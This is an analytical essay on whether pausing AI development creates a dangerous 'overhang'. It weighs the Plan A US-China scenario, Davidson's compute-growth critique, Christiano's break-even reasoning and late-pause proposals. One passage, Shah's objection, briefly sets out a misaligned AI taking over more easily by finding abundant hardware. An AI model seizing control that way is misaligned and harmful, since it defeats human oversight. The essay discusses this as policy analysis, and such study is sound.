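The strongest recent case for the second and third premises concerns a proposal by people who want to slow AI down. *AI 2040* (2026), also called Plan A, describes in detail a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, publish all research on AI methods and forbid AI systems from rapidly improving AI. AI still advances, mostly through larger training runs, and reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. The two countries then hold it at that level for several years.

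In the scenario, the stock of chips keeps growing throughout, because the countries' caps on production slow its growth but are much too loose to stop it. The countries cap growth in their total production of compute and robots at fourfold a year, and the American limit for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. Later they allow one doubling a year.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought compares these chips to flammable structures that a city builds while holding a fire outside its gates. According to the scenario's supplement, compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold over the three years. One more year at that rate and six slower ones, at about 0.2 orders of magnitude each, add roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

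Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase in compute by 2033 is two tenfold steps, so the explosion would be 5², or 25, times faster. Four tenfold steps by 2040 would make it 5⁴, or 625, times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

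These results are very sensitive to the figure of five. In a list of open research questions, AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) gives a best guess that cutting compute tenfold would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, implies that it would be about 3.2 times slower.

| Speed-up per tenfold compute | One year becomes, in 2033 | One year becomes, in 2040 |
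|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan's square-root rule) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The column for 2040 isn't credible as a forecast. It assumes that one relationship holds over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A reader of the critique also objected that some steps in research take a fixed time. An experiment that needs a week to give a result still needs a week, however many chips the lab has. The column for 2033 is easier to believe, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepts something like it. He said in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, that a path to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take only a month in 2033.

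Most of the usual rebuttals don't apply here. The plan keeps developers buying chips, so demand doesn't fall. Researchers keep their jobs and gain experience with ever larger models. Davidson adds that companies would publish methods that the rules forbid anyone to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try.

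The AI Futures Project proposes making the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the other's new data centres, leaving the world with roughly the compute it had before the deal.

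Davidson doubts that the countries would carry out the punishment. Detecting a violation might take days, which could be too long, and a cheater could copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres. His main reason is that if the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice much of its own economy to punish it, and would then fall further behind. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but its reserves from before the deal, which both countries would keep, are only a tenth as large.

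Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be enormous, so that countries use the threat only against something worse. When the interviewer asks whether the deal might collapse with the data centres intact, leading to a much faster intelligence explosion, he agrees that this worries him. But he argues that countries would hold back only if they thought the danger was fairly small, and that by then they would have had years to study it. His argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his greatest concern is that regulators won't.

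Davidson would rather begin by banning new data centres and chip factories and let methods improve slowly. If that deal broke down, developers couldn't leap ahead as far, because they would still need time to build the data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that did it. His reasons for preferring more chips are that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, new kinds of AI may defeat existing safety techniques, and plentiful compute would let developers use designs that are safer but less efficient.

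Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but points out that restricting chips first is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later, whereas reversing a build-up would require them to destroy valuable data centres.

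## Is a late, fast catch-up worse than no delay, and is the argument self-serving?

Even if the first three premises hold, a pause does net harm only if the time lost after it is worth more than the time gained.

### Grace's case for delay

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who co-founded AI Impacts, goes through the reasons that people worried about AI had given her for not trying to slow it down. Three of them are about speed itself:

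- If developers build what they can as soon as they can, progress will be smoother. One group will find it harder to shoot ahead of the rest, and people will have a more accurate idea of what AI can do.
- If a developer can afford only a limited delay, perhaps because it has a small lead over its rivals, it should save the delay until safety researchers have more advanced AI to study.
- If progress depends on something that grows at its own pace, such as money for hardware, pushing ahead now leaves less room for speeding up later. The world then spends longer with AI that is advanced enough to learn from but not yet catastrophic.

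Grace finds all of these plausible but "also plausibly wrong". She knows of no decisive analysis and doesn't attempt one.

Grace's own case for delay is that a one-year pause gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so only a tiny part of that time has to be useful. Countries that can't cooperate now may be able to in two years. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020, so a campaign that wins one year may win more. Grace also prefers actions that are good under most assumptions, such as slowing a dangerous technology, to clever plans that are terrible if one assumption fails. The strong form of the overhang argument looks more like one of those plans, since it means continuing to develop a technology that may be catastrophic because of a prediction about what would happen after a pause.

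Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, and so count a delay that can't last forever as no delay. People who assume that a backlog of chips and methods must lead to a complete catch-up may be making the same mistake.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that slowing AI down would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because computing power and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Such an AI would find more hardware to run on and would need less of it. This is close to the original meaning of "hardware overhang", and it applies to any delay, even one that ends gradually with no quick catch-up. But the effect should be modest for a short pause that also reduces spending on chips, and the world's defences could improve in the same period. Shah also objected that a slowdown would mostly restrain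 the companies that take safety seriously. Rules aimed at "AGI companies", for example, might miss firms that say they only build powerful tools.

Grace has since become more emphatic, arguing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop AI too much, and that badly designed rules often just slow things down. She also sees little risk that AI development, once stopped, would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy, by contrast, considers a future without superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

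Grace's second point works better against the fear of a permanent pause than against the fear of overhang, because how fast development resumes matters even if it is sure to resume. In her first point, she also assumes part of what is in dispute. If the strong form of the overhang argument is right, a badly designed pause raises the risk of catastrophe, so slowing AI too much or in the wrong way would not be a minor harm.

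### Who has to prove what?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* describes the delay of dangerous AI as the first-order effect of a pause, and faster progress afterwards as a second-order effect. Second-order effects are sometimes larger than first-order ones, but the essay recommends presuming they aren't until somebody has worked through the details.

Belrose starts from the opposite presumption and thinks that, because governments don't pause most new technologies, advocates of a pause must show that its benefits would significantly outweigh its costs. One commenter on Grace's essay argued that technological progress has been the main source of humanity's success, and that this is a strong reason to be wary of stopping almost any of it. In a related dispute, Shah complained, with some justification, about people who assert a conclusion and then discuss how much scrutiny the other side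 deserves. Both presumptions are reasonable, but neither helps much in estimating the two effects.

The essay against overhang risk grants that a steady climb from 0 to 10 "capability points" over ten steps of time might be better than staying at 0 for nine steps and gaining all ten points in the last one. The steady climb gives researchers more time with powerful models. But the comparison depends on AI becoming dangerous at exactly 10 points. If it becomes dangerous at 2, the steady climb gets there at step 2 and the paused world only after step 9, so the pause delays the danger by about seven steps. The comparison also depends on developers gaining all ten points at the end, and on what researchers learn from harmless models still holding for dangerous ones.

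The author then argues that a pause reduces late-stage time only if the catch-up takes less time than the final stretch before superintelligence would have taken without the pause. The author expects that stretch to last a couple of years at most, so developers would have to catch up within months, or perhaps a year, for the loss to be large. The author thinks this unlikely because many steps in AI development have to happen in sequence.

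That judgement looks less secure than it did in 2023, because Kokotajlo estimates that a year's progress might take only a month under Plan A. But his estimate assumes that chips accumulate for years. In the example based on Gan's model, a 12-month pause shortens the climb by about seven months, a real but much smaller loss.

Logan, who calculated the 32,000-fold jump, argued instead that large sudden changes are risky even if most progress on safety won't come from studying advanced models. Governments, companies and the public also need time to adjust, and extra time with weak AI may not prepare them for strong AI.

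### The break-even point in numbers

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose dangerous AI is two years away. Safety researchers will spend the first year working with ordinary models and the second with nearly dangerous ones. A year of their work is worth 1 with ordinary models and *w* with nearly dangerous ones.

A one-year pause that starts now adds one ordinary year. Developers may later make up a fraction *c* of the delay. If all of that time comes out of the nearly dangerous year, the pause gains 1 and loses *cw*, so it does harm if *w* is greater than 1/*c*. If the catch-up shortens both years equally, the pause loses *c*/2 + *cw*/2, so it does harm if *w* is greater than 2/*c* − 1.

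| Share of the delay made up | Time lost after the pause | Harmful if all the loss is late and *w* exceeds | Harmful if the loss is evenly spread and *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 months | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 6 months | 2 | 3 |
| A quarter | 3 months | 4 | 7 |
| None | 0 | never | never |

If AI progress fully catches up after a pause, dangerous AI arrives on the same date as it would have without one, so the pause has only added time early on and removed the same amount later. Almost everyone in this debate thinks the later time is worth more, so a pause followed by a full catch-up would do harm. If there is no catch-up, the pause helps no matter how valuable the later time is, so the dispute is about partial catch-up.

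The example counts only time to prepare. It leaves out the benefit of postponing a catastrophe that happens anyway, the cost of postponing AI's benefits, and the shock of sudden change that worried Logan.

### How much is late time worth?

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop a way of training models on human feedback, did a similar calculation in 2023. He had argued that holding back this method would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then face more abrupt change. The AI company Conjecture had criticised this argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, objecting that getting more out of existing systems to avoid surprises itself makes AI more capable sooner, and that a small advance today can grow into a large one.

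Christiano replied that faster progress now tends to bring slower progress later. In his example, making AI look one year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only about half a year. The rest of the schedule depends on investment, chips, new products and the training of new researchers, which all take time. If years near the end are worth twice as much as years now, the gain and the loss cancel out. His figures, applied in reverse to a pause, match the second row of the table.

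Christiano thinks late years may be worth far more than that. He judged most of the safety community's work to be at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he put the average difference lower. If *w* were 10 and all the lost time came from the end, a one-year pause would do harm once it took away more than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. He also expected far more people to work on safety and other preparations once the danger seemed close.

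Belrose's reading of history in *AI pause will likely backfire* supports a high value for *w*. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, debated philosophy and ran small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute led much of the theoretical work and has since admitted that it failed. Belrose feared that a pause in 2023 would confine researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, and that they would make little progress with them.

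One critic in the comments replied that if safety research needs ever larger models, even an effective slowdown would be bad. That doesn't quite follow, because a slowdown without any catch-up doesn't reduce the time available to study larger models. The same critic agreed that a fast takeoff is more likely if governments stop AI temporarily and then remove every limit.

Christiano gave the clearest numerical case for worrying about overhang, but he still favored slower progress. He thought AI advances had probably done more good than harm until around GPT-3 and more harm than good since then, though less harm than people would think if they ignored overhang. He added that he might well change his mind if it turned out that really good safety work began only once researchers had dangerous enough systems to study.

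Christiano's half-year figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the little evidence on it is mixed. A researcher at AI Impacts replied to him with preliminary results from a small set of data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of later progress. If that is generally true, speeding up now does not slow progress later, and a pause would not lead to much catch-up either. The researcher warned that the data were probably incomplete and the statistics far from rigorous, and still guessed that Christiano was right.

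If capability grows in proportion to *e^(kt)*, multiplying it once by *m* brings every later milestone forward by ln(*m*)/*k*. That time gain stays constant even though the capability gained keeps growing, as Conjecture argued. In the same model, a one-year standstill delays every later milestone by exactly one year. The disagreement therefore depends on what keeps growing while AI itself stands still, such as the supply of chips, because any catch-up must come from that growth. This is why the fourth premise is much harder to defend for a pause that also covers chips and research.

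Extra chips that speed up AI research could also speed up safety research, so a shorter final stretch of AI development wouldn't necessarily contain less safety work. The chips would help courts, legislatures and human inspectors much less. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) hopes that AI systems will do much of the safety research, since human researchers are too few and too slow, but he notes that even AI systems will need enough time.

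### Early and late pauses

The table assumes that the pause begins while models are still ordinary. If it begins when they are already nearly dangerous, the paused year counts as late time. Researchers then gain close to *w* and lose at most *cw*, so the pause helps unless developers make up the whole delay. Researchers would have only one generation of models to study during the pause, and they might learn more from a series of stronger ones. Even so, a late pause is much easier to defend against the overhang argument than an early one.

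This is the thinking behind the backup plan in Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026). Alexander thinks the chances of survival are highest with a global pause, preferably one lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he would have the safety-minded companies that are ahead stop together for as long as their lead lasts. They would stop at the last possible moment, so that AI systems on the brink of superintelligence could help with the research. He admits that this is dangerous. "SURA" is his name for the rival view that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

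Irving objects that a company can pause on its own without giving up its lead for nothing, because it can resume training if the pause doesn't persuade others to join. A failed pause would probably be short and leave little backlog. But a company that stopped now and resumed months later would have used up some of its lead before the time Alexander considers most valuable.

Waiting to pause is also risky, because nobody knows exactly when models become dangerous. A company that plans to stop at 9 points on a capability scale will stop too late if the danger begins at 7. Carlsmith proposes preparing the means of stopping, which he calls "building the brakes", before anyone is sure they are necessary. He lists overhang among the ways restraint could do harm, but he worries more that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He concludes that the case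 for an ideal form of restraint is quite strong, and that the hard questions are about what countries can achieve in practice.

### Is the argument an excuse?

Altman's conduct has made some people doubt that the argument is sincere. In February 2024, about a year after he had cited compute overhang as a reason to build AGI soon, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he hoped to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand global chip production. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who wrote *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both pointed to the contradiction, since making more chips would add to the surplus of computing power that he had given as a reason to hurry. The LessWrong user yams went further and alleged profiteering.

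Altman's defenders can reply that no backlog builds up if developers use new chips as soon as factories deliver them, and that more chips might make progress smoother. This reply works if overhang means room to scale up quickly, but it is a weaker defense of the slow takeoff that Altman said he wanted. By Davidson's reasoning, more compute makes an intelligence explosion faster, even if the chips were never idle. The new factories would therefore have made takeoff faster unless they brought AGI forward by enough to offset this.

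Money can't explain why everyone else holds the view. Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, when *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* came out. Davidson wants to limit chips and still considers overhang a serious problem. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops some of the most advanced models. He stresses that he speaks only for himself, and he argues for restraint despite the risk of overhang.

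Conjecture argued that investors, journals and the public reward people who make AI more capable, so clever people will find arguments for doing it more easily than arguments against. It wanted such arguments to meet a higher standard of evidence for that reason. Shah disagreed that this described safety researchers. In his experience, their colleagues expect them to work on safety, and many of them feel uneasy about contributing to a technology that could end humanity. He also said that hardly anyone had put effort into persuading them to advance AI. He could think of only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by somebody else.

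Few of the questionable motives Grace lists involve money. Some people hope that AI will let them live far longer, and a delay could mean they die just before that becomes possible. Others dislike sounding like Luddites, find creating minds too interesting to give up, or want to avoid conflict with friends who build AI. These motives could influence people with no stake in any company. Not everyone hides them. Bostrom's analysis, for example, openly counts only the interests of people now alive.

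None of this makes the argument wrong. Altman could be insincere about overhang and still be right, and supporters of a pause also have reputations and causes to protect. Motives matter more here because nobody has measured how fast developers would catch up or how much an extra year late in development is worth, so people rely on expert judgement. Altman's report that many at OpenAI favoured AGI soon with a slow takeoff deserves less weight because their employer stood to gain from AGI arriving soon.

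People's recommendations are a better guide to whether they take overhang seriously. Someone who does should favour measures that reduce it, such as limiting chip production during a pause, as Davidson proposes, or lifting the limits in stages, as Stein-Perlman suggested. Altman accepted that limits on compute might one day be needed, but his reported chip plan would have increased chip production.
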